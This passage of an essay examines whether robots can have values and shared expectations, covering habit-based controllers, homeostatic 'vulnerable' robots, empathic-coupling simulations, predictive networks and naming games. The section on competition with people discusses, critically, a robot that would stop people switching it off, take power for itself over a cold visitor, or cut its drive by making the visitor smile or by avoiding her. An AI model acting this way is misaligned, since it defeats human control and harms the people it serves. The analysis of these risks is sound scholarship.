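*Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2022) describes a later version in detail. Whenever the robot enters an unfamiliar region of the space, the controller stores a record called a node. The node contains the robot's sensorimotor state at that moment, the rate at which that state was changing, and a weight. It does not record whether the behaviour turned out well, and the controller has no reward signal.

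One time unit later, the node begins to influence the motors. The controller averages the rates of change stored in the nodes near the robot's current state, counting closer nodes more heavily, and changes the motor settings accordingly. It also adds a sideways pull back towards a familiar path if the robot has drifted off it. Where there are no active nodes nearby, the motors vary at random, which is how new paths begin. The controller sets only the motors. The next sensor readings depend on the robot's surroundings, so a path can become a repeating loop only if those surroundings return the sensors to earlier readings.

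Each node starts with a weight of 1,000, which then changes according to a simple rule:

change in weight per time unit = −5 + 2,000 × closeness

Closeness is 1 when the robot's state exactly matches the node, and it falls quickly towards 0 as the two move apart. A node that the robot never revisits loses 5 per time unit and disappears after 200. One time unit spent exactly at the node would add a net 1,995, enough for the node to last another 399 time units without a visit. To survive in the long run, a node needs an average closeness of about 5/2,000, or 0.0025. The robot can therefore spend most of its time away from a habit without losing it, as long as it returns often enough.

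Each simulated robot drove around a square arena whose opposite edges were joined, so a robot that drove off the right side reappeared on the left. A source moved around the arena in a circle, pausing once per lap. Some robots had light sensors, and others had sound sensors that responded to how fast the robot was approaching or moving away from the source. None of them had a task. Egbert and Barandiaran ran ten robots of each kind and analysed one of each that showed a wide variety of habits. Some of the others quickly settled into a single pattern and stayed in it.

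The seeing robot developed several patterns, which the researchers identified by looking for nodes that it kept revisiting. In one, it circled the moving light. In another, it avoided the light and drove in loops with squarish corners. A third appeared at around time 250 and then stopped until about time 1,250. At 5 per time unit, each node would have lost roughly 5,000 in weight during that gap, so the earlier repetitions must have built up several times the starting weight.

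The hearing robot also learned to circle the source. From above, its behaviour looked the same as the seeing robot's, but its sensors and motors went through a quite different sequence. Egbert and Barandiaran then compared 50 runs with each sense and found that motor activity was significantly more alike between runs with the same sense than between runs with different senses. Whether or not habits are values, the robot's senses had influenced which habits could stabilise, though nobody had programmed that influence.

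### Whether a habit is a value

Egbert and Barandiaran go further and say that a habit "*needs* to enact itself in order to persist", so a robot with habits has, in a basic sense, a problem of its own. A self-driving car that takes someone to dinner solves only the passenger's problem. They admit that the robot's body is not at risk, since its wheels and sensors would survive the loss of every habit. The robot could lose the pattern that links its sensing to its movement.

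But a river also cuts a bed that keeps it on its course, and Egbert and Barandiaran themselves compare their controller to a drainage basin. Silting up isn't bad for the river. If the robot's habits are values and the river's course isn't, something other than persisting through repetition must distinguish the two.

Kiverstein and colleagues distinguish "mere" active inference from "adaptive" active inference. Two pendulums that hang from the same beam can fall into step, and a theorist can describe each as inferring the other's motion and reducing its prediction error. This is "mere" active inference, because neither pendulum can do anything to change its situation. In "adaptive" active inference, a system chooses between courses of action according to the prediction error it expects from each. Kiverstein and colleagues think that models of the adaptive kind might capture sensorimotor autonomy.

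Egbert and Barandiaran's controller looks closer to the pendulums. At a given distance, a node with a weight of 5 pulls as hard as one with a weight of 5,000. No part of the controller responds when a habit declines, so the robot is no more likely to repeat a habit that is about to vanish than one that is secure. The sideways pull corrects small departures from a path, but it does so whether the habit is secure or nearly gone. Di Paolo's adaptive cell, by contrast, detects that it is running out of energy and acts before it is too late.

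Another habit-based controller, presented by Woolford and Egbert in *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, partly meets this objection. According to Safron, Hipólito and Clark's summary in *Bio A.I* (2023), the controller evaluates its own paths and strengthens or weakens them depending on how well they support a larger pattern of coordination. A robot using it learned to discriminate between objects without an external score. Checking behaviour against an internal standard is closer to valuing something than strengthening behaviour through repetition is, although the designers chose the kind of standard.

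It is also unclear whether the value would belong to the habit or to the agent. A smoker who is trying to quit doesn't want her habit to survive, however strongly it tends to. Egbert and Barandiaran suggest looking at the agent's whole network of habits, which the agent would have to maintain as its surroundings changed, though they say this needs further work. It would at least explain how a habit can be bad for the agent, since one habit might crowd out all the others.

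The model weakens Di Paolo and colleagues' objection that a fully designed robot can only follow its design. Egbert and Barandiaran chose the decay rate of 5 and the reinforcement rate of 2,000, but they didn't choose the squarish loops. The loops also resemble the background in one respect, since they guide the robot's behaviour without any stated rule or description of the arena.

Such habits are still far from concern for a visitor. A home robot might develop a habit of shutting the window every evening at nine, and that habit might break down if somebody moved the armchair. But the habit would be just as likely to persist whether the visitor was cold or much too hot.

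### Bodies that can be damaged

Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio object that this leaves open the crucial question of "whose goals?" They think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own meta-goal. Organisms preserve themselves through homeostasis, the regulation of body states within limits compatible with life. In creatures with minds, Man and Damasio say, feelings express how well that regulation is going. A machine with something like homeostasis might likewise gain a source of motivation and a way to evaluate its behaviour. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* summarises their advice as building a robot that can sense threats to its own existence.

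Man and Damasio want the robot to be soft because soft materials can register what happens to them in fine detail. A soft arm stretches, tears and wears gradually, so its condition can get better or worse long before it fails, whereas a rigid metal arm may work normally until something snaps. They cite engineers who had already made electronic skins that locate damage and circuits that heal themselves. With these, a robot could detect a tear in one arm, favour the other and seek repair. Man and Damasio predict that such machines would show equivalents to feeling and work better across a range of environments, but their article is a proposal and reports no robot that does this.

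Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, try to get from vulnerability to care for others. Damasio is one of the co-authors. They borrow from Heidegger and Nietzsche, but their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An embodied agent is part of its environment, so events there can change its sensors, its motors and the way it makes decisions.
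2. Disorder tends to increase, so an agent that spends no energy on upkeep drifts towards a terminal state, in which nothing it does has any effect.
3. An agent that strives to persist must therefore regulate itself to stay away from terminal states.
4. More control over its future makes this easier, so the agent has a reason to seek more control.
5. Other agents are part of its world, and supporting them can extend what it is able to sustain, even beyond its own lifetime. Care for others may therefore emerge from its concern for itself.

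The control in the fourth step is called empowerment. In the simplest case, where every action has one definite result, an agent's empowerment over one time step is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results it can bring about. A robot that can roll to any of four places has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If its wheels come off, all four commands leave it where it is, and it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Terminal states also have zero empowerment, so agents that seek empowerment tend to avoid them.

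The third step assumes that an agent will strive to preserve itself. Physics explains why the agent is in danger, but not why it would try to escape. A candle also drifts towards a terminal state, but it does nothing to save itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues supply the motive by adopting Spinoza's idea of *conatus*, that each thing strives to continue in its being. Natural selection explains why animals strive, but an engineer or some artificial form of evolution would have to make a robot do so.

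The fifth step is weaker. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that agents can often gain control by pooling resources and information, but concede that empowerment can also be zero-sum. An agent that forces another to serve it may increase its own empowerment while greatly reducing the other's. They describe their work as a research programme and leave open, among other questions, whether having vulnerable bodies is enough to make agents help others reliably.

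### Simulated agents that needed food

Yoshida and Man provide some evidence on that question in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and a longer report, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). They started from an experiment by the primatologist Frans de Waal, who found that capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh would share food when only one of them could reach it.

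In the simplest simulation, an agent called the Possessor has food and can either eat it or pass it to a Partner, which can only receive it. Each agent has an energy level of High or Low. At every step, a High level has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to Low, and it stays there until the agent gets food. The run ends if either agent is Low for ten steps in a row.

The Possessor learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. The reward depends on the agent's drive, a number that is larger the further the agent is from its preferred state:

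reward = constant × (drive before − drive after)

Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor under four conditions, with 20 runs of each. In two of the conditions, they added the Partner's drive, with a weight of 0.5, to the Possessor's own.

| Condition | Possessor can observe Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in Possessor's drive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food; short runs |
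| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, needed or not; long runs |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, when the Partner was Low; long runs |

The arithmetic explains most of this. Yoshida and Man set the drive at about 0.05 for High and 3.00 for Low, so dropping from High to Low raises it by 2.94. Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. If the Possessor passes the food, it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to Low, which raises its drive by 0.29 on average. If only its own drive counts, it gains nothing from passing and does better to eat. If the Partner's drive also counts, at half weight, reviving the Partner is worth 1.47 and passing has a net benefit of 1.18. Over a single step, any weight above 0.1 would be enough to favour passing. Merely observing the Partner's hunger changes none of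 these numbers.

The design of this simulation therefore guaranteed that agents would help only if the designers gave them a reason to. Yoshida and Man then tried two more complex settings. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions to a trapped Partner. In the other, both agents moved about a field, and an agent whose energy fell too low could not move until its partner fed it. Random accidents could also immobilise either agent. In both settings, agents learned to help only when their drives were coupled.

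The field result matters most for the argument from mortality to care. Each agent might later need the other to rescue it, so it had a selfish reason to keep its partner alive. The agents were vulnerable, mortal and dependent on each other, but they didn't learn to help without coupling. These were small networks in a very simple world, and agents with longer lives and better memories might learn to return favours. But Yoshida and Man conclude that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis.

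So far, the simulator had given agents direct information about each other's energy. In a final experiment, each agent displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its internal state. The Possessor learned what its own expressions meant and used that knowledge to read the Partner's. In the row of five positions, agents with trained decoders and coupled drives survived an average of 2,147 to 2,812 steps, depending on the set-up. Those that could read the Partner but had no coupling lasted only about 350 steps. The researchers were surprised that coupled agents with untrained decoders also did fairly well there, at 1,125 to 1,628 steps.

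This method works because both agents turn internal states into expressions in the same way. A home robot that signals a low battery with an amber light couldn't work out from its own light what a shivering visitor needs, so it would have to learn that from people.

### Whether a need that a designer chose is the robot's own

Froese and Ziemke's objection to the robot with a thirst input applies here too, since calling a variable "energy" doesn't make it a need. Yoshida and Man anticipate this objection and argue that homeostatic parameters are not arbitrary, because an agent's viability depends on them. That is true of animals, but in the row and field simulations Yoshida and Man themselves set the ideal energy level at 0 and ended a run if an agent's level fell below −1. They could have chosen other numbers, and the agents would have pursued those just as well.

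Organisms don't choose their limits either, so a better test is to change the number and leave the rest of the body alone. If an engineer sets the home robot to recharge at 40 per cent rather than 20, it will carry on as before. But lithium battery cells suffer permanent damage if their voltage falls too low, however the software is set. Human body temperature is like the voltage limit, because a person whose body settled at 30 °C would soon be in serious trouble. The robot therefore needs to stay above the damaging voltage to keep working, whereas the 20 per cent threshold is only a setting.

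A car requires oil in the same sense, but oil doesn't matter to the car, and the car does nothing to keep itself supplied. A soft robot that detected a tear, protected the damaged arm and sought repair would have both a real limit and behaviour organised around it. Yoshida and Man add that a vulnerable agent becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens. This was true of their field agents, because a starving agent couldn't move to fetch food. A physical robot with all three features would seem to have needs of its own in a modest sense. Froese and Ziemke could still object that it doesn't make its own parts, and anyone who doubts that a bacterium has a point of view will have the same doubt about the robot.

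### Whether such robots would compete with people

Suppose the power fails on a cold night, and the emergency battery can either run a heater for the visitor or recharge the robot. An ordinary robot has nothing to gain from the decision, but one that needs the charge does. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine pursuing almost any goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve the goal. Man and Damasio recommend making self-preservation the goal by which the robot evaluates everything else, rather than just a side effect of its other goals.

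Christov-Moore and colleagues answer that robots which share our vulnerability would understand human needs better, and that mutual recognition of those needs would lead to cooperation. But understanding someone's needs also makes it easier to exploit them. The agents with cognitive empathy had perfect information about their partners' hunger and still let them starve. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that a robot's social behaviour would depend heavily on its environment and on the bodies of the agents around it, so their argument doesn't guarantee how a robot would behave on the night of the power cut.

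Yoshida and Man's coupling gives a more definite answer, and it lets us calculate what would happen. Suppose both agents are Low and there is only one portion of food. At a weight of 0.5, eating reduces the Possessor's combined drive by 2.94 and passing reduces it by 1.47, so the Possessor feeds itself. The food-sharing simulation never tested this case, because the food didn't run out and the Possessor could eat first and pass on the next step. A home robot with the same weighting would recharge itself rather than help an equally needy visitor. A designer could reverse the decision by choosing a weight above 1.

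The visitor's safety would then depend on the weight that the designer chose, and engineers could put a similar term into a robot with no needs at all. Defenders of vulnerable robots can reply that the term would be just another arbitrary number in a robot without needs, like the thirst input. In a robot with needs, the visitor's discomfort would feed into the same process that makes the robot look after itself. The two machines would work differently, but the vulnerable one would not obviously be safer.

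Coupling can also go wrong when the robot has to judge distress from appearances. Its drive falls whenever it *detects* less distress, so it could lower the drive just as well by persuading the visitor to smile or by staying out of the room. People sometimes avoid a suffering friend for a similar reason. The simulated Possessor could not hide its Partner's expression or look away from it, so the experiments don't show whether a coupled robot would learn to help when avoidance was easier.

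## The case that robots can learn shared expectations by prediction

If a home robot has to learn from people what a visitor's shiver means, it might learn the rest of the background the same way. Predictive-processing theorists and many roboticists think it could. They define a background as a generative model that an agent has learned, and they think two agents share it to the extent that their models have come to predict each other. This definition doesn't require an agent to have a metabolism or face the threat of death.

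The robot learns this model through its own sensors and movements, rather than having a neutral description of the world loaded into it. In *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics*, Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues (2023) explain that roboticists now use "world model" to mean the world from the robot's own point of view. They compare this to Uexküll's *Umwelt*, but avoid calling the point of view "subjective" because philosophers still dispute whether a robot can have a subjective point of view.

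Mutual prediction alone is too weak a test of a shared background. A cat and a mouse may predict each other quite well, but nobody would say they share one. The definition becomes more plausible if the two agents also expect the same things of their surroundings, and if each expects the other to have these expectations. A theory of how people come to do this already exists.

### How people learn a culture's expectations

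In *Cultural Affordances*, Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer (2016) start from the puzzle of how children everywhere master most of their culture's expectations by the age of five, although adults explicitly teach them few of these. By four, children already have implicit biases about ethnic groups, and minority children typically prefer the dominant group to their own. Parents seldom teach such things on purpose, so children must learn them in some other way.

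An affordance is a possibility for action that the surroundings offer to a creature with certain abilities. An unpaved road affords walking to anyone with working legs. Ramstead and his co-authors call this a natural affordance because a creature can use it by relying on regularities in its environment. A conventional affordance also depends on what people expect of one another. In their example, a red traffic light affords stopping both because drivers regularly stop at red lights and because they share norms and rules about doing so. In the cold living room, the open window is a natural affordance, but the visitor's remark affords getting up only among people who have expectations about guests and hosts.

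Ramstead and colleagues propose that people learn conventional affordances through "regimes of shared attention", which are cultural practices that direct what participants attend to. Suppose a parent looks up whenever a guest comes in, and a toddler follows the parent's gaze. The toddler gets many chances to learn what guests do and how adults respond, and fewer chances to learn about other things in the room. Later, the child looks up at guests too, and a younger sibling follows her gaze. Expectations guide attention, and learners acquire the same expectations from what they attend to.

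Predictive processing provides a mechanism for this loop. Ciria, Schillaci and colleagues (2021) explain in *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics* that the theory treats attention as the setting of precisions. A parent who directs a child's attention therefore changes both which signals reach the child and how much the child learns from them.

According to Ramstead and colleagues, shared expectations exist in artefacts and built environments as well as in brains. This should help a robot, because a thermostat at hand height and a chair that faces the other chairs reflect what people expect to do in a living room. A robot that learned to move around that room would be learning from people even when no one was there.

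Their proposal also offers a way around the dispute between enactivists and predictive-processing theorists over representation. They suggest that basic perception and action have no content, meaning that nothing in them is true or false of anything, and that people acquire content by taking part in social practices. A robot could then start without an inner description of the room, but it would need people to take part with. This makes their theory more demanding than one on which a robot could learn everything by watching. Their proposal is still a framework with hypotheses, and they say that how children acquire biases remains an open question. Roboticists have tested simpler versions of the idea.

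### Networks that work at several speeds

Jun Tani's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology builds robot controllers that learn by prediction, and White uses this kind of architecture in his proposal for ensouled robots. The controllers are recurrent neural networks, in which the state at one moment feeds into the state at the next. They have several layers, and each layer has a time constant, τ, that sets how quickly it changes:

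new state = (1 − 1/τ) × old state + (1/τ) × input

In one of the group's networks, τ is 2 in the lowest layer and 8 in the highest. At each step, the lowest layer keeps half of its old state and the highest keeps seven eighths. After five steps, about 3 per cent of the original state remains directly in the lowest layer and 51 per cent in the highest. The lowest layer can therefore follow the details of an arm movement, while the highest follows the order in which movements occur.

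Predictions pass down through the network's layers, ending in a prediction of what the robot will see and what its joint angles will be. A motor controller then moves the joints to the predicted angles, which is an example of active inference. When the robot sees something other than what was predicted, the error passes up through the layers and back through the last few dozen time steps, and the network uses it to revise its estimates of what was happening during those steps.

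The network revises these beliefs so as to minimise a quantity called free energy:

free energy = prediction error + w × divergence of the revised belief from the prior

The prior is again the earlier expectation. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. For two bell curves of equal spread σ, it is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Moving a belief by a given distance therefore produces a larger divergence when the belief is narrow. Without this term, the network could use whatever belief best fitted each observation, however unlikely that belief was in advance.

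A simplified case shows what the weight w does. Suppose there is one hidden variable, the robot expected it to be 0, and the observation suggests that it is 1. If σ is 1 and the prediction error is also half a squared distance, the network has to find the belief *m* that minimises

½(1 − m)² + w × ½m²

The answer is m = 1/(1 + w), the precision-weighted average again, with w as the relative precision of the prior. When w is 0.005, m is 0.995, so the robot almost completely accepts what it saw. When w is 3.4, m is about 0.23, so the robot mostly keeps its expectation. Tani's networks rescale the terms and use larger weights in higher layers, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

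The weight also affects what the network learns in training. If w is large, the prior has to match each revised belief closely, so it becomes narrow and predicts one particular continuation. If w is small, the prior can remain a broad average of what has tended to happen next. Tani's group describes the narrow prior as a strong intention and the broad one as a weak intention.

### Two robots imitating each other

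Wirkuttis and Tani (2021), in *Leading or Following?*, studied what happens when two simulated robots with these networks try to imitate each other but have learned different habits. Both had learned the same three arm movements, A, B and C, which a person had recorded by controlling a humanoid robot. Each movement lasted 40 time steps. The first robot had learned to follow A with B 20 per cent of the time and with C 80 per cent of the time, and the second had learned the reverse.

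Each robot then watched the other's hands and kept revising its beliefs about the last 70 time steps. Wirkuttis and Tani trained some networks with a w of 0.005 and others with a w of 3.4, and tested them in three pairings. They counted how often the robots did the same thing when at least one of them was doing B or C. The table gives averages, and the figures for B and C add up to 100 per cent.

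| Weights (robot 1, robot 2) | Robot 1 chose B: alone, then together | Robot 2 chose B: alone, then together | Movements matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 and 3.4 | 22%, then 70% | 75%, then 73% | 56% |
| 3.4 and 3.4 | 24%, then 17% | 75%, then 61% | 31% |
| 0.005 and 0.005 | 22%, then 52% | 44%, then 20% | 42% |

When the weights differed, the robot with the large weight led and the other followed. Two robots with large weights mostly kept to their own habits. Two with small weights each moved towards the other's habit and overshot it. Wirkuttis and Tani put the chance rate of matching at 32 per cent, and only the mixed pair matched significantly more often than that.

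The observed matching rate of 56 per cent doesn't show that the follower copied the leader move by move. The chance rate of 32 per cent holds only if both robots keep to the proportions they learned in training (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). By the time the follower was choosing B 70 per cent of the time, the same formula gives 0.70 × 0.73 + 0.30 × 0.27, or 59 per cent, for two robots that ignored each other, and the observed rate is no higher than that. The formula is rough because it leaves out the moments when one robot was doing A.

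The follower's change from 22 to 70 per cent is better evidence of following, and so is a difference between the robots' networks. In the fastest layer, the average divergence between revised beliefs and priors was 109.1 for the follower and 0.4 for the leader. The follower was greatly changing what it had been about to do in response to what it observed.

The robots came to share a tendency to choose the same next movement. They already had the same kind of body and the same three movements before they met. Wirkuttis and Tani froze the connections in both networks during the interaction, so the follower learned nothing that would last. Left alone again, it would presumably go back to preferring C. A guest who defers to a host about where to sit does something similar, but a background consists of expectations that people carry from one situation to another.

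The researchers also decided in advance who would lead, by fixing the weight w. People constantly switch between leading and following, often within a sentence. Wirkuttis and Tani suggest that future robots should learn to adjust the weight themselves, perhaps during the interaction. This would require precision weighting, and Ciria and colleagues found that, as of 2021, researchers working on cognitive robots had paid it limited attention.

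Some of the group's earlier experiments involved people. Wirkuttis and Tani report that Chame and Tani paired a humanoid with a person and saw the same tendency to lead or follow, depending on the weight. Their experiment was a single run without quantitative analysis.

### Learning words together with actions

Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues added language to this kind of network in *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024, published in *Science Robotics* in 2025). They wanted to know whether a robot that has learned some combinations of words and actions can work out the rest. A person who understands "grasp red" and "move blue left" will usually understand "move red left" without being taught it.

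The researchers recorded a robot arm handling blocks of five colours on a table. The arm performed eight actions: grasping a block, moving it in one of four directions, and stacking it on a green, blue or yellow one. They recorded each of the 40 combinations of colour and action ten times, with the blocks in different places. Every recording came with a short sentence such as "put green on blue".

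The network has one stream for vision, one for the arm's joint angles and one for language. A layer above them links the streams through a code of ten numbers. The language stream uses the code to produce the sentence, and the upper layer has to predict the same code at every moment of the action. Training penalises any difference between the prediction and the code. Because ten numbers can't store every detail of a video, the network has to organise sentences and actions in similar ways.

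To get a plan from the trained network, the researchers give it a sentence, freeze its connections, and adjust its beliefs until it predicts that sentence. The movement those beliefs predict is the plan. The procedure also works in reverse, so the network can infer the sentence from an observed action.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues varied the size of the vocabulary and the share of combinations the network saw in training, then tested it on the rest. They measured error as the difference between the sequence the network predicted and the real recording, on the paper's own scale.

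| Vocabulary | Combinations in training | Error on new combinations | New combinations put into words correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 colours × 8 actions | 32 of 40 | 0.036 | 71% |
| 5 × 8 | 24 of 40 | 0.050 | 68% |
| 5 × 8 | 16 of 40 | 0.071 | 52% |
| 5 × 6 | 24 of 30 | 0.049 | 62% |
| 3 × 3 | 7 of 9 | 0.066 | 59% |
| 3 × 3 | 3 of 9 | 0.123 | 41% |

When the network was trained on 32 combinations, its error on new sentences was close to its error on familiar sentences with the blocks in new places (0.031). When it failed, it usually predicted the right movement with the wrong block, or the wrong movement with the right block.

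The researchers conclude that learning a wider variety of combinations makes a network better at new ones. But the larger vocabularies also came with more training sentences, which accounts for some of the improvement. A network trained on 24 sentences had an error of about 0.050 whether the full set had 30 combinations or 40. With the larger set, it was still better at putting actions into words.

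When the researchers plotted the codes, similar actions lay close together, and "grasp" always fell between the moving and the stacking actions. In the larger vocabularies, this arrangement was much the same for every colour, so a network that has learned most combinations of action and colour can work out a missing one. Nobody had given the network a definition of "grasp", and the word's place among the others came from how the actions looked and how the arm moved. This is a small example of an unstated expectation that guides the understanding of a sentence.

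The important issue in learning a background this way is how much experience it would take. A language with a hundred nouns, a hundred verbs and a hundred adverbs has a million combinations, which no child or robot could practise one by one. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues expect the required experience to grow with the sum of the elements, here 300, rather than their product. If they are right, the apparent endlessness of the background is much less of an obstacle. Their experiments are far too small to show this, and they call for tests on a much larger scale.

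*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a follow-up in which simulated robots explore for themselves. According to the page for its data set, *Robotic agents for "Curiosity-driven development of language"*, curiosity made learning faster and larger vocabularies again helped greatly. The robots first memorised particular pairs of sentences and actions, and generalised only later. When they had to learn exceptions, their performance dipped and then recovered, much as children who have been saying "went" say "goed" for a while.

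The arm in the 2024 experiments never carried out its plans. Each plan took several minutes to compute, and an error of a single pixel in the low-resolution image could have put the gripper several centimetres off. A more serious problem for the question of sharing is that the arm had no partner, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues call the absence of communication a major limitation. The robot and its makers shared a vocabulary of at most 20 words, but only in a weak sense, because the makers wrote the sentences, the network learned to match them, and its learning had no effect on how anyone else used the words.

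### Agreeing on names

Tadahiro Taniguchi's group in Japan has modelled the part that is missing here, how two agents come to agree on names for things. *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which two agents view the same objects from different angles. Neither agent can inspect the other's internal states, and nobody tells them which names are right.

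In each round, both agents look at one object and form their own impression of it. The speaker then proposes a name, choosing at random but favouring names that fit its own impression. The listener may already have a name for the object. It adopts the new one with this probability:

acceptance probability = the smaller of 1 and P(impression | proposed name) / P(impression | current name)

Each probability is the listener's estimate, based on its own beliefs, of how likely an object with that name would be to make the impression that this object made. After a series of objects, the listener updates its beliefs about what the names mean, and the two agents swap roles.

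Suppose a visitor and a robot are both looking at a wide cup without a handle. The robot is the listener and currently calls the cup "ba". It estimates that 60 per cent of things called "ba" look like this, and 20 per cent of things called "du" do. The visitor says "du". The acceptance probability is 0.2/0.6, or one third, so the robot draws a random number between 0 and 1 and switches to "du" if the number is below one third. Otherwise it keeps "ba". If the robot had been using "du" and the visitor had said "ba", the ratio would have been 3, which the formula caps at 1, so the robot would certainly have switched.

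Suppose the visitor's view of the cup favours "du", so she proposes "du" 80 per cent of the time and "ba" 20 per cent, and the robot's beliefs stay fixed for now. In a given round, a robot that uses "ba" switches to "du" with probability 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27. A robot that uses "du" switches to "ba" with probability 0.2 × 1, or 0.20. In the long run, these switches balance when the robot uses "du" four sevenths of the time, or about 57 per cent.

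An observer who could see the cup from both sides and knew both sets of beliefs would multiply the evidence from the two viewpoints, if the two names were equally common to begin with. That gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for "du" and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for "ba", so the probability of "du" is 0.16/0.28, which is also 57 per cent. A robot that accepted every proposal would use "du" 80 per cent of the time, ignoring its own evidence, while one that ignored the visitor would use it 25 per cent of the time. The acceptance rule combines both sets of evidence even though the robot never sees the cup from the visitor's side, because how often she proposes each name depends on her evidence.

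The rule is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. Taniguchi and colleagues prove that the whole game, including the learning, works as such a sampler for a single model that contains both agents.

They tested the game on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. One agent saw the digits upright and the other saw them rotated by 45 degrees. They scored how well each agent's categories matched the real digits, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and chance gives about 0. Agents that played the game scored 0.78, compared with 0.65 and 0.68 for agents that never communicated. A method with direct access to both agents' inner states scored 0.81. The players scored 0.91 on a similar scale for agreement about names.

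A repeat of the test used photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetables. Agents that played the game scored 0.76 and 0.77 on categories, those that didn't communicate scored 0.64 and 0.65, and those that accepted every name scored 0.52 and 0.50. Accepting every name was worse than not communicating because each agent adopted the other's early mistakes.

The two agents shared expectations in a fuller sense than those in the other experiments. Both agents' expectations changed, and the changes lasted. Each agent became better at sorting its own observations because of what the other had seen.

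### Playing the game with people

*Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (2023) describes an experiment on whether people follow such a rule when they play together. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues report in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025) that the players' acceptances were in line with the rule. They then replaced one of the two people with a computer agent.

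In the newer experiment, 69 people played online. Each person and the agent had only partial information about the objects they were naming. One version of the agent used the acceptance rule, another accepted every name, and a third rejected every name. Okumura and colleagues compared the results with what an ideal reasoner would conclude from both partners' combined observations. They contrast this goal with ordinary supervised learning, which treats the person's label as the truth and in which the machine's understanding can't go beyond that label.

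Pairs of people and agents got better at categorising the objects as they played. The agent that used the rule ended up with names significantly closer to the ideal than those of an agent that learned only from its own observations. People's decisions to accept or reject a name were also close to the probabilities the rule gives, though other rules that favour well-fitting names might have matched them too.

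But the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the agent that used the rule and the one that accepted everything, after correcting for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore gives little support to the distinctive part of the theory, that the listener should weigh each name against its own evidence. It doesn't prove that the two agents are equally good, and 69 people divided among three conditions is not a large sample. One possible explanation for the result is that people's categories were good from the start, so an agent lost little by deferring to them, whereas both partners in the simulations began as novices.

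The difference could matter for a home robot even if average scores don't show it. A robot that accepts every name would learn to call the cat "doggy" if a toddler did. It also couldn't contribute what it can sense and people can't, such as the temperature by the window.

### From names to a whole culture

Taniguchi's group draws a much broader conclusion from the game. According to their collective predictive coding hypothesis, a language is to a society roughly what a learned representation is to a brain. Each person sees a small part of the world, people accept or reject one another's words based on what they have seen, and the shared language comes to summarise everyone's experience. If a robot joined in, its experience would also help shape the language.

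*Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (2023) extends the game from two agents to any number and tests it on artificial data and real images. But *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) calls it an open question whether human communication can carry out this kind of inference. The mathematical proof applies to agents that follow the rule, while people also adopt words because a friend uses them or because they want to sound like experts.

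The game also assumes joint attention, since both players already know which object the name is for. *Generative Emergent Communication* defends this assumption by noting that infants can share attention before their vocabulary starts to grow quickly. That is a fair defence of the game as a model of how children learn words, but a robot would need to be able to share attention before the game could begin. People use much of their background to work out what somebody is talking about. When the visitor says that it's cold in here, nobody has pointed to the window, the thermostat or her hands. In Ramstead and his co-authors' theory, the learning happens largely through the direction of attention, which the naming game leaves out.

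For all three kinds of experiment, the researchers also drew up a short list of possibilities in advance: three movements, 40 sentences, or ten names in the image tests. The agents had to find out which item their partner or teacher would choose. Garfinkel's couple had no such list when they worked out what each had left unsaid.

Defenders of the approach can reply that every learning method starts with toy problems, and that a model with more layers and more experience would draw up its own list. The networks form categories that nobody gave them, and in the grid of colours and actions they apply old expectations to new cases. These results support the claim that robots can learn expectations through prediction and then adjust them to a partner's, but they give much less reason to think that the same process would yield everything a host knows about guests.

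People also demand that others meet their expectations, as Garfinkel's students found, and the experiments with robots contain nothing like this. A listener in the naming game that hears an unlikely name will probably just keep its own. A robot that had watched enough traffic would register an error if a car ran a red light, but the other drivers would also think that the car should have stopped. The robot could learn to predict their anger too, and to stop at red lights to avoid it. Its prediction error would not reveal whether it was then treating the light as a rule or only as a good predictor of angry drivers.

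## Jeffrey White's proposal for ensouled robots

A robot that stops at red lights only to avoid angry drivers has no reason to stop once drivers no longer mind. Jeffrey White thinks that some people hold their values more firmly than this, and that a robot could too. His ensouled robots would form a lasting purpose as they developed and use it to judge what people expected of them.

White posted *Variable Value Alignment by Design* in January 2024 as a forthcoming contribution to *Embodied Intelligence 2023*. He evidently revised it afterwards, since the current text cites articles from later in 2024. It extends an idea that White (2022) had introduced in *On a Possible Basis for Metaphysical Self Development*. The 2024 argument goes roughly as follows:

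1. People have different value orientations, some of them perhaps irreconcilable, so telling an engineer to align a robot with human values doesn't specify which values.
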